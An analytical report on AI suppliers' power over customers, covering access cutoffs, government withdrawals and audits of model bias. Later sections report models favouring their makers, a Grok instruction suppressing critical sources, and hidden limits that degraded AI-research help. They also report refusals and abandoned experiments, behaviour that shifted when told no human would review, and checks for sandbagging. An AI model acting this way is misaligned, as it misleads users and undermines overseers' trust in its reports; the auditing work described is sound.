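Such gaps are common when a resource has only recently become valuable. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, argue that AI creates demand for things whose ownership nobody had settled. Few people asked who could copy millions of web pages until developers trained models on them. Publishers then sued. The genetic testing company 23andMe collected samples from millions of customers and in 2018 gave a drug company access to the data for research. Beraja and Yuchtman expect innovators to make large profits from such resources, followed by lawsuits and political fights over who should get the money.

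Their argument extends to the requests that businesses send to rented models, though they don't discuss these. When the bakery's manager changes the agent's order because of a school holiday, her correction is a small piece of know-how. It used to be worth nothing to anyone outside the chain, so nobody put a price on it in a contract. Now it could help a company build a better ordering agent. The software company pays the model owner for each request but isn't compensated for the information the request reveals.

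Even a clear property right to its data might not earn one customer much. Suppose the records of 100 bakeries would be worth $1 million to a maker of ordering software, and the records of any 99 would be worth $995,000. A bakery that refused to sell would cost the buyer only $5,000, so a buyer that dealt with each bakery separately could pay each one $5,000 and get all the records for $500,000.

The bakeries might still benefit overall if the shared know-how led to better or cheaper software. The software company has more to lose, because its advantage lies in instructions that it has refined over several years and sends to the model owner with every request.

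### Why a supplier might keep its word

A supplier caught using its customers' private data to compete with them could lose far more than it gained. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion at an annual rate. Suppose it could earn an extra $50 million by studying the requests of companies in one industry, and that being discovered would cost it 1 percent of a year's revenue, or $680 million. This would be profitable on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 7 percent.

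The dispute over zero retention supports this argument up to a point, because customers did hold back from models whose data rules they disliked. But they were reacting to a policy that Anthropic had announced, and fear of losing customers is a weaker restraint on a use of data that nobody outside would notice. A supplier might also take a greater risk with its reputation for an industry worth tens of billions of dollars than for bakery software, where it has little reason to take any.

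### Can an outsider check?

Customers can verify some of these promises. If the data is stored in a customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, the customer can see who has opened it and can cut off access. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads the company's work on such systems, says these designs give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than a written policy does. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, such as how to handle software updates and appeals. The supplier's machines must still process each request, so the customer has to trust the supplier not to keep a copy.

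Outside auditors provide another check. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers its API and business products. For such a report, an accounting firm tests over several months whether a company's security controls worked as described. The report can show whether the company restricted access to its logs, but isn't designed to show why the company launched a product.

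A customer could look for signs of forbidden training by planting an invented fact in its requests, such as the name and location of a flour mill that doesn't exist, and asking later models about it. If a model reproduced the invented fact, that would be strong evidence of training on the customer's data. If it didn't, the supplier might still have trained on the data, because models don't reproduce everything in their training data.

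No comparable test exists for market research. An employee who has seen that bakery orders are growing can suggest a new product without copying any requests. To find out whether that happened, someone would need access to the supplier's internal emails and planning documents, the kind of access the European Commission had when it investigated Amazon's use of merchants' data.

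## Case reports: access to AI withdrawn, restricted or forced

Lost access is better documented than suppliers' use of customer data because customers have complained about it in public and suppliers have had to explain themselves. A customer notices at once when its supplier stops serving it, but can't easily tell whether the supplier has studied its data. The best-known disputes between companies concern software for programmers, where the owners of the models also sell tools that compete with their customers' products.

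### Windsurf and a purchase that never happened

Windsurf sold an AI coding assistant that let programmers choose among models from several developers. In early June 2025, soon after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice. Windsurf also lacked direct access to the newer Claude 4 models, though The American Bazaar noted that the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot had it.

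Windsurf kept part of the service running with Claude capacity from other companies, presumably cloud providers that resell the model. That wasn't enough for all its users, so it stopped offering the affected models directly to people on free plans and trials. Those users could still get access by opening an account with Anthropic, paying it directly and connecting the account to Windsurf (known as "bring your own key"). Windsurf also cut its rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a competing Google model, by a quarter.

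A model owner loses less money by cutting off a rival if the rival's users can supply their own keys. Refusing to serve a rival normally means losing its fees. But Anthropic could still earn fees from Windsurf users who wanted Claude enough to open an account, while Windsurf could no longer resell access to them. Programmers who didn't want the trouble could switch to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

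Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

Even if a shortage forced Anthropic to turn some customer away, it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity and that Anthropic had refused. After the sale to OpenAI fell through, Cognition, the maker of Devin and already an Anthropic customer, announced on July 14 that it was buying Windsurf instead. Two days later, Windsurf announced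 that all its paying users now had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the newer models it had lacked in June. This timing fits Kaplan's first reason better than his second, although Anthropic was also adding capacity from Amazon that year.

### OpenAI loses access to Claude

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who called this use "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

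OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude's answers with those of its own models. The tests included coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI replied that developers routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Anthropic's promise that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

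Both companies accepted that a developer may test a competitor's model, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had done more than that. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the same comparison can be used to evaluate a model or to improve one. If OpenAI finds that Claude writes better database code, it has both a benchmark result and a reason to train GPT-5 on more database code.

OpenAI lost only a point of comparison. It had its own models to work with and released GPT-5 six days after the announcement. The rule is harder on a small company. If the bakery's software company trains a small model to order flour and checks its orders against Claude's, it may be measuring quality or building a replacement for Claude. If Anthropic decides it is building a replacement and closes the account, the company loses the model its product runs on.

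### Cursor and the deadline that passed

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed ending the supply on November 12, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor could keep using OpenAI's existing models until then but would not get new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

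OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. That testimony concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything and praised its team. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel over a change of ownership only for a limited time, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

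Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk responded with "I couldn't care less", while Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI. OpenAI's withdrawal gave Anthropic a chance to win business, and hours after the announcement an Anthropic co-founder said that Anthropic would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. A little over a year earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, citing a shortage of capacity.

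Cursor's users stood to lose OpenAI's models from the tool's built-in menu. They could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. The research firm IDC judged in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. IDC expected the decision to push the market toward closer ties between each model and the software that runs it.

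On November 12, OpenAI extended the deadline instead of cutting off access, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported that it had set no new one. On December 2, OpenAI announced an agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirmed that the deal covers the GPT-6 family. Grok Build also offers models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, so the closer ties that IDC expected haven't yet shut competing models out of this tool.

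OpenAI gained from the dispute. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the new agreement puts stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and technical progress by both teams made it possible. OpenAI may have genuinely feared distillation and been satisfied by better safeguards, or it may have used the threat of leaving to get better terms than its old contract with Cursor gave it. Both may be true, and the announcement contains too little detail to show how much each mattered.

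Cursor therefore kept every OpenAI model it already had. It got no new ones for about three months, and in that time its customers had to decide whether to stay. Some may have moved to Codex because they expected a cutoff that didn't happen, but nobody has published figures.

### A supplier's influence over who buys its customer

Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its models because of a possible buyer, and OpenAI gave notice to Cursor because of an actual one. Such decisions can affect who owns a business that depends on a model, even if the model's owner holds no shares in the business.

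Suppose two companies want to buy the bakery's software company. A cash register maker would pay $10 million. An AI developer would pay $12 million, but only if the software can keep running on the competitor's model it was built for, because rebuilding it would cost $3 million. If the competitor announces that it would end the contract after such a sale, the AI developer can offer only $9 million. The cash register maker then wins and may have to pay little more than $9 million, at the expense of the software company's founders.

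The threat has less effect on a very large buyer. SpaceX went ahead with its $60 billion purchase of Cursor even though OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor. SpaceX had its own Grok models and Anthropic's Claude to offer. Windsurf's sale to OpenAI collapsed, but no one has shown that Anthropic's decision contributed to that.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the partners who got it first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable.

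The stated danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The evidence was less clear on how much it improved the search for new flaws. The program's partners needed help finding flaws, while outsiders with bad intentions would have gained most from help exploiting them. Epoch's results therefore support keeping the model from the public more strongly than they support the claim that partners could do a great deal of good with it.

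A head start protects people only if somebody uses it to repair software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, and a few repairs in widely used software could protect more people than thousands elsewhere.

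Companies that did similar work without the model were at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a bank asked two security firms in May 2026 to test its systems, and only one of them was a Glasswing partner. The partner could offer a test with a model its competitor couldn't buy. If the bank then signed a three-year contract with the partner, the other firm would still be without that business long after it got access to an equally good model.

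It is less clear that Anthropic gained by withholding the model. It might have earned more by selling the model widely at a high price, which suggests that its safety reason was sincere. But Anthropic was so short of chips that spring that it was rationing Claude, and it may not have been able to serve everyone who wanted a large new model. In that case, it lost much less revenue by limiting the release.

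The restriction didn't last long in its original form. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. By November the company was selling one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, was available to everyone, and Mythos 5.2 was available to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that applied for it.

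One test in the companion paper to *The Inference Bottleneck* is whether everyone with a comparable need can get access, including the owner's competitors. An application process comes closer to meeting it than a list of chosen partners does, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. A small security firm it refused would have no independent body to appeal to.

### Limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5.2

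Anthropic placed a different kind of limit on the models it released on November 9, 2026. It held back some of their skills during training, so customers get models that never fully learned them. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes what the company disclosed. ChatGPT-6, a product of Anthropic's main competitor, wrote the article, so the article's judgments deserve some caution, but its account of the limits is specific.

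Anthropic limited its new models' skills that could most directly speed up the development of leading AI models. Its examples were making the software that runs on AI chips more efficient and improving the design of large language models. The company estimated that the new models perform about as well in these areas as Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. It did not limit more traditional machine learning or interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. A separate mechanism sends a narrow category of requests to an older model, Opus 5, and Anthropic said users can see when this happens.

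The safety argument is that AI that helps design better AI could speed up progress too much for people to test each new model properly. A company that believes this has reason to keep such skills out of a product that anyone can rent. The argument is stronger if other developers do the same, since otherwise a customer who needs help with chip software could use a competing model.

For a competing developer, the limit puts Anthropic's newest model about two months behind in the work that matters most to that developer. This handicap is modest, but it would grow if Anthropic kept those skills at the same level in later releases. The limit is more unfair if Anthropic's own researchers have an internal version with the full skills, which competitors would gladly pay for, than if they use the same limited model and Anthropic's research slows along with everyone else's.

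The bakery would not notice any of this, because ordering flour requires neither skill. Its software company might notice if it tried to run an open-weight model on its own chips. More efficient chip software would make that cheaper, so limiting help with writing it could slightly raise the cost of leaving Anthropic. The company would still have help at the level of Opus 5.5, as well as other developers' models.

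Customers cannot easily check how narrow Anthropic's limits on the model are. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the model often refused a few AI research tasks, but saw no meaningful sign that it was secretly underperforming. By disclosing the limits, Anthropic at least let customers compare models before relying on one. It would be much harder to detect a supplier that secretly trained a model to do certain work badly.

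### A government withdraws two models

Owners can also lose control over access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreign countries and people. The models were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

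Customers lost the two models for 19 days. A software company that had moved the bakery's agent to Fable 5 on June 10 would have had to return it to an older Claude model or switch suppliers within the week. The disruption would have been small because the change was so recent. It would have been much worse if the government had acted six months later, after the company had rewritten its instructions for the new model and stopped testing them on the old one. Neither the bakery nor the software company could have prevented this by obeying Anthropic's rules or paying for a better contract, because Anthropic's terms let it suspend service when the law requires it.

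The same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before releasing them. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government's actions amount to one in practice. It cites the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

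No rule requires AI developers to get government permission before selling a model, as a licensing system would. But a developer that has seen the government take two models off the market will probably ask before releasing its own, because a delay before launch is less disruptive than a withdrawal after customers have built on the product. One forced withdrawal may therefore have given the government influence over many later releases without any further order.

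An informal system can move faster than a legislature, which helps when a new model turns out to be dangerous, but developers and customers can't read its rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) describes this situation as of early November. Without published criteria, a software company can't estimate how likely the government is to withdraw the model it plans to use, or tell whether officials treat all developers alike. A company in Stockholm is even worse off, because it depends on the decisions of a foreign government whose export rules aren't designed to protect it.

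### The Pentagon and the supplier it could not direct

In most of these cases a supplier restricted a customer, but in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon the customer objected to the supplier's limits on use. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger the systems that use them.

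The designation threatens Anthropic's sales to other businesses as well as its direct sales to the military. A contractor that has built Claude into a product for the Pentagon may have to replace it, and a company that hopes to win military contracts has a reason to choose another model now. The government can therefore reduce demand for Claude even among businesses that do not object to Anthropic's rules.

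On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The rulings don't directly contradict each other because the two designations had different legal bases. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on October 13 the company asked all the appeals court's judges to take up the case. In mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the September ruling as standing in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

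The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In the government's view, a supplier with firm views about permitted uses might use that ability at a critical moment. This argument is close to Hart's account of ownership, in which the owner decides what happens in situations the contract leaves out, which here are military operations.

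The ruling concerns what Anthropic could do, and doesn't establish that Anthropic ever changed a model to interfere with a military operation. The reasoning would also apply to other suppliers such as OpenAI and Google, which can also change the models they run for customers. If a supplier's influence were enough to make it a risk, the Pentagon would have to run models from its own copies of the weights, and even then the developer's training would shape how the models behave. Anthropic stood out because it had openly asked for limits, and the California court treated the government's response to that openness as unconstitutional.

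The bakery depends on its supplier in much the same way, but unlike the Pentagon, it cannot punish a supplier by warning other customers away. Whether a model owner's control amounts to power over a customer depends heavily on what the customer can do in return.

### How long the restrictions lasted

| Case | How long the restriction lasted | What customers could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | About six weeks until it got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude through other providers or users' own accounts, and Gemini |
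| OpenAI's access to Claude, 2025 | No announced end, with an exception for benchmarking and safety tests | Its own models |
| Cursor, 2026 | About three months without new models, none without existing ones | OpenAI's older models, Claude and others |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two months until a similar model was on general sale | Weaker models |
| Claude Fable 5.2's research limits, 2026 | In force since November 9 | Roughly Opus 5.5's level of help, and other developers' models |
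| Commerce Department's order, 2026 | 19 days | Older Claude models and competing ones |
| Pentagon's designation, 2026 | Still in force in mid-November | Models from other suppliers |

Most of these customers had an alternative, and several got their access back within weeks or months. In these cases, the owners could mainly delay and disrupt their customers' work. Even a delay can be serious for AI-run production, since a bakery needs flour every day. If its agent stopped for six weeks, the chain could switch to a second model with some loss of quality, or pay people to place the orders if anyone there still knew how to do it.

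The amount of notice depended heavily on the customer. Windsurf got less than a week, while Cursor, which had a custom contract, got 76 days. A large customer can also offer a supplier something in return for continued service. SpaceX could agree to new protections for OpenAI's models, and at the time it was renting Anthropic much of its computing capacity. None of the coding companies regained access through a regulator, although Hetzscholdt notes that the European Commission ordered Meta to restore competing AI assistants' access to WhatsApp for the time being.

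In every case the official reason was at least plausible, but the suppliers also had a commercial interest in acting as they did. Their conduct is better evidence of which one motivated them than their statements alone. Anthropic's claim to be short of capacity looked less convincing when Windsurf's competitors kept their access, while OpenAI's concern about its terms looked more convincing when the company returned to Cursor after getting stronger protections.

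### The cases nobody hears about

Nearly all the companies in these disputes are well known, and most build AI models or coding tools. No case here involves an AI supplier cutting off an ordinary business, such as a bakery, to take its customers. Such businesses may be safer because few model owners want to compete with them. They may also get less attention, since journalists are much more likely to write about a $60 billion purchase than about a small firm's closed account.

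Public cases are a poor guide to how often owners use their power, because threats that work don't become public. Suppose suppliers renew 1,000 contracts in a year and threaten to cut off 50 of the customers unless they accept worse terms. If 48 give in, the public hears of two disputes. It would also hear of two if suppliers had threatened only two customers and both had refused. Someone who knew only the public cases couldn't tell whether suppliers had threatened 5 percent of customers or 0.2 percent.

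A few famous disputes can also make cutoffs seem more common than they are, because nobody reports that a supplier renewed a contract on the usual terms. Cursor had bought models from OpenAI for nearly four years before the dispute, but those years of ordinary service got far less attention than the three months that followed. A customer that gives in to a threat, however, has a reason to keep quiet, because a complaint would tell its clients that the service they rely on could stop.

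## Experiments and audits: whether AI systems favor their owners

A supplier's AI system could steer a customer toward certain products without the customer noticing. If the bakery's manager asks an assistant to compare three ordering agents, she gets one answer and has no neutral answer to check it against. Researchers can look for bias by asking models from many companies the same questions and comparing the answers.

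### How models describe their makers' controversies

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about each story in up to 25 ways, such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, without being told whose model had written them. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result.

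Finke and Casper estimated how favorable an answer should be, given the model, the story, the prompt and the grader, and then measured how much more favorable than that estimate each company's models were about their own maker. A simple average would be misleading because some models give more favorable answers about every company and some stories are more damaging than others. Suppose that favorability runs from 0 to 1, that other companies' models average 0.40 on a story about xAI, and that xAI's Grok models usually score 0.05 higher than the others. Grok would score 0.45 on that story if it were impartial, but about 0.60 with the partiality they measured for xAI.

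| Company | Partiality toward itself | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

For the first four companies, chance alone would produce results this strong less than once in 100,000 tries. xAI's figure equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's equals about 0.14, too small to notice in a single answer.

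The test included models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. At each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may really be less partial, or they may be better at recognizing a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models raised the possibility that the user was testing them, for instance with an invented article. Such suspicion could also have increased their measured partiality, since a model that treats an article as possibly fake will give less weight to the bad news in it.

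The stories concerned controversies, not purchases. A model that plays down a lawsuit against its maker might still recommend a competitor's roster software.

### A preference that follows a name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested for a cruder kind of favoritism, a model's preference for itself over its competitors. It reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models, mostly using a word game. The model gets a list of good and bad words and must write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with good words and a competitor's with bad ones 87 to 98 percent of the time.

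GPT-4o's preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the API without telling the model its name. They could restore or reverse the preference with one line of instructions.

| How GPT-4o was reached and what it was told | Words placed in GPT's favor over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98 percent |
| API, no name given | 53 percent |
| API, told that it was ChatGPT | 94 percent |
| API, told that it was Gemini | 0.2 percent |

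Models also favored an invented name, Kingo, when their instructions gave them that name. The company that writes an agent's instructions can therefore influence this bias as much as the model's owner can. If the bakery's software company calls its agent BreadBot, the agent may favor BreadBot. Telling Gemini to be neutral did not help.

Word games probably exaggerate the effect because they give the model only two names, whereas a manager comparing ordering agents also supplies prices and features. But Lehr and colleagues found the same tendency in more realistic tasks, when models rated job candidates and AI technology proposals with some link to the models' makers.

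### Better products and shared tastes

A model may also favor its maker's product because the product is good. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three AI judges, the judges gave much higher scores to models from their own makers, mostly because those models translated well. After a correction for quality, the advantage on the hardest texts was 0.034, enough to raise the three judges' average by about 0.01. An audit of the assistant's advice on roster software would need a similar correction before anyone could call the advice biased.

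Some biases favor AI-written work in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which models and people chose between descriptions written by AI and by humans. Five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time. Models had no detectable extra preference for text from their own maker, and the data would very probably have revealed a preference of 5 percentage points. The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but used the original experiment's public counts.

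If this carries over to ordering agents, a flour mill could sell more by having any leading model write its catalog. That would give AI developers as a group more business without favoring the developer whose model does the buying.

In other cases, the owner has no obvious way to gain. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics in commerce and culture. Gemini and GPT markedly favored American brands and other American entities, while DeepSeek's answers were more balanced. A Swedish software company could lose customers this way even if Google and OpenAI earned nothing from it. A likely cause is that these models' training texts contain more about American companies.

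### When agents do the shopping

An agent that buys things turns such preferences directly into sales. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online store. The experimenters varied the store's listings at random to measure which changes caused an agent to choose differently. Given the same assortment, the three models produced very different market shares for the products.

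A buyer's choice of model can therefore matter to a seller as much as a price cut. Suppose 1,000 bakeries each spend $2,000 a month on flour through the same ordering software. If one model sends 30 percent of that money to a particular mill and its replacement sends 20 percent, the mill loses $200,000 a month, even though its flour and prices are the same and nobody meant to harm it. The exact shares in the experiment are out of date because all three models are from 2025. But the mill's problem would remain as long as models choose differently, and would recur whenever an owner released a new version.

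None of this shows that the models favored their owners' goods. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers a way to test for that. It is a simulated market, free for others to use and extend, in which some agents represent synthetic customers and others represent synthetic businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, may negotiate, and complete sales. The simulation measures how well the market serves both groups and how easily someone can manipulate the agents.

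A researcher could add a shop that belongs to the owner of one of the models, then change only the model behind the customers' agents. If the owner's shop sold more under every model, it would probably just be a better shop, but if it sold more only when the owner's model did the buying, that model would be favoring its owner. Such a test could measure the biased routing that theory predicts when an owner profits from its own tools and users don't check.

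### One line in Grok's instructions

The audits can't show whether anyone intended the behavior they measure. An incident at Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025 shows that a deliberate change is easy to make. Users noticed that the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). If this is accurate, the incident is evidence of weak internal checks rather than company policy, and it means that a single employee could change what Grok told users about the company's owner without any retraining.

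The users found the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's instructions. If xAI had kept them secret, users would have had to infer the instruction from Grok's answers, which would have been difficult. After the reversal, Grok told Nolan that Musk does amplify disinformation. The instruction can't explain Grok's high score in Finke and Casper's test, because that test used later models.

### Where a bias comes from and whom it pays

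Finke and Casper consider three explanations for their results. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the bias by accident, for example by training on employees' internal writing, which is likely to be favorable to their employer. Or the models may have developed the bias without anyone's choices leading directly to it.

Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude are consistent with either of the first two. Finke and Casper quote a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude not to privilege the company's interests when helping users, and another in which it asks Claude to be "quite cautious" about causing the company reputational or financial harm. The second passage is mainly about actions by Claude that Anthropic could be blamed for, but a model could easily apply it to bad news about Anthropic too.

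A bias that an AI system learns from training data can still make money for its owner. If an assistant happened to recommend its maker's roster software too often, the maker would earn the same extra income as if it had planned the bias, and would have less reason to look for the problem. Once someone measures the bias and tells the company, leaving it in place becomes a choice. Repeating the audit on later models would therefore be better evidence of the company's intentions than the first audit was.

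### Hidden limits on AI research

When an AI system does worse work for some customers, this is harder to detect than biased advice. Anthropic deliberately made one of its models do this for a short time. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing leading language models. According to the technical document published with the model, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), these limits, unlike those for cybersecurity and biology, "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's methods included rewriting the customer's request, adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran, and giving it a small amount of extra training.

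Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The document disclosed the limits, but customers couldn't tell which answers the limits had weakened. After criticism, Anthropic switched to a visible system that passed affected requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The hidden version lasted two days, and an Anthropic employee later called it "a mistake", according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

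Those two days made later suspicions easier to believe. On November 24, two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with disclosed limits, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude tried to sabotage research "at every stage". MadRobot counted nearly 3 million views of his post. Another developer compared two image models trained on his own work, one built with Claude and one with Google's Gemini. He said that removing Claude's changes made his projects run 1.6 times faster. Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work".

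The developers' evidence can't distinguish sabotage from poor engineering. Comparing two projects built by different models doesn't show why one went worse, and slow code often results from ordinary mistakes. Breunig suggests that a model that eagerly makes unrequested changes can look like a saboteur. He also warns that a model's apology isn't evidence of sabotage, although users may take it as a confession.

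METR's more systematic tests in November 2026 found frequent refusals but no meaningful sign of secret underperformance. According to Hetzscholdt, some of the refusals came from the model itself. METR looked for deliberate underperformance by analyzing records of the model's work, and acknowledged that this could miss sophisticated behavior or a decision that the model never put into words.

An earlier METR evaluation is also evidence against general sabotage. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. A model that routinely spoiled AI research would be unlikely to do well at that. However, METR tested the model before its release, and the agreement let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

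Refusals and early exits can still waste a customer's money. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of certain research tests. Unlike a hidden flaw, a missing experiment is something the customer can see.

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Code identical tasks under three descriptions. The first was plain, the second added that the code would help train a new model, and the third added that no human would review it. When the task was to speed up chip software, the added descriptions raised the cost of a session by 42 to 62 percent and lowered quality by 25 percent. In a larger repeat, the loss of quality was smaller and could have been due to chance, while the extra cost was more consistent. When the task was to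 repair a faulty training program, Claude Code found the same fix every time but took 5.7 steps on average instead of 4.8, perhaps because it checked its work more carefully.

### How to test whether rivals get worse service

The same approach could show whether an owner gives its competitors slower or poorer service. An auditor would need to compare accounts that differ only in whether their holders compete with the owner:

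1. Open several accounts of each kind, with the same plan, region, spending and age.
2. Send the same requests from all of them within the same minute, and repeat this for several weeks.
3. Record the delay, the speed of the answer, any usage limits or refusals, and which model replied.
4. Let graders score the answers without knowing which account received them.
5. Send the requests through the owner's own application as well, to see whether it gets better service than any outside customer.

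If the model refuses 2 percent of requests from ordinary accounts and 4 percent of those from competitors, an auditor would need about 1,140 requests from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also need several accounts in each group, because a single account might be slow for reasons unrelated to whether it belongs to a competitor.

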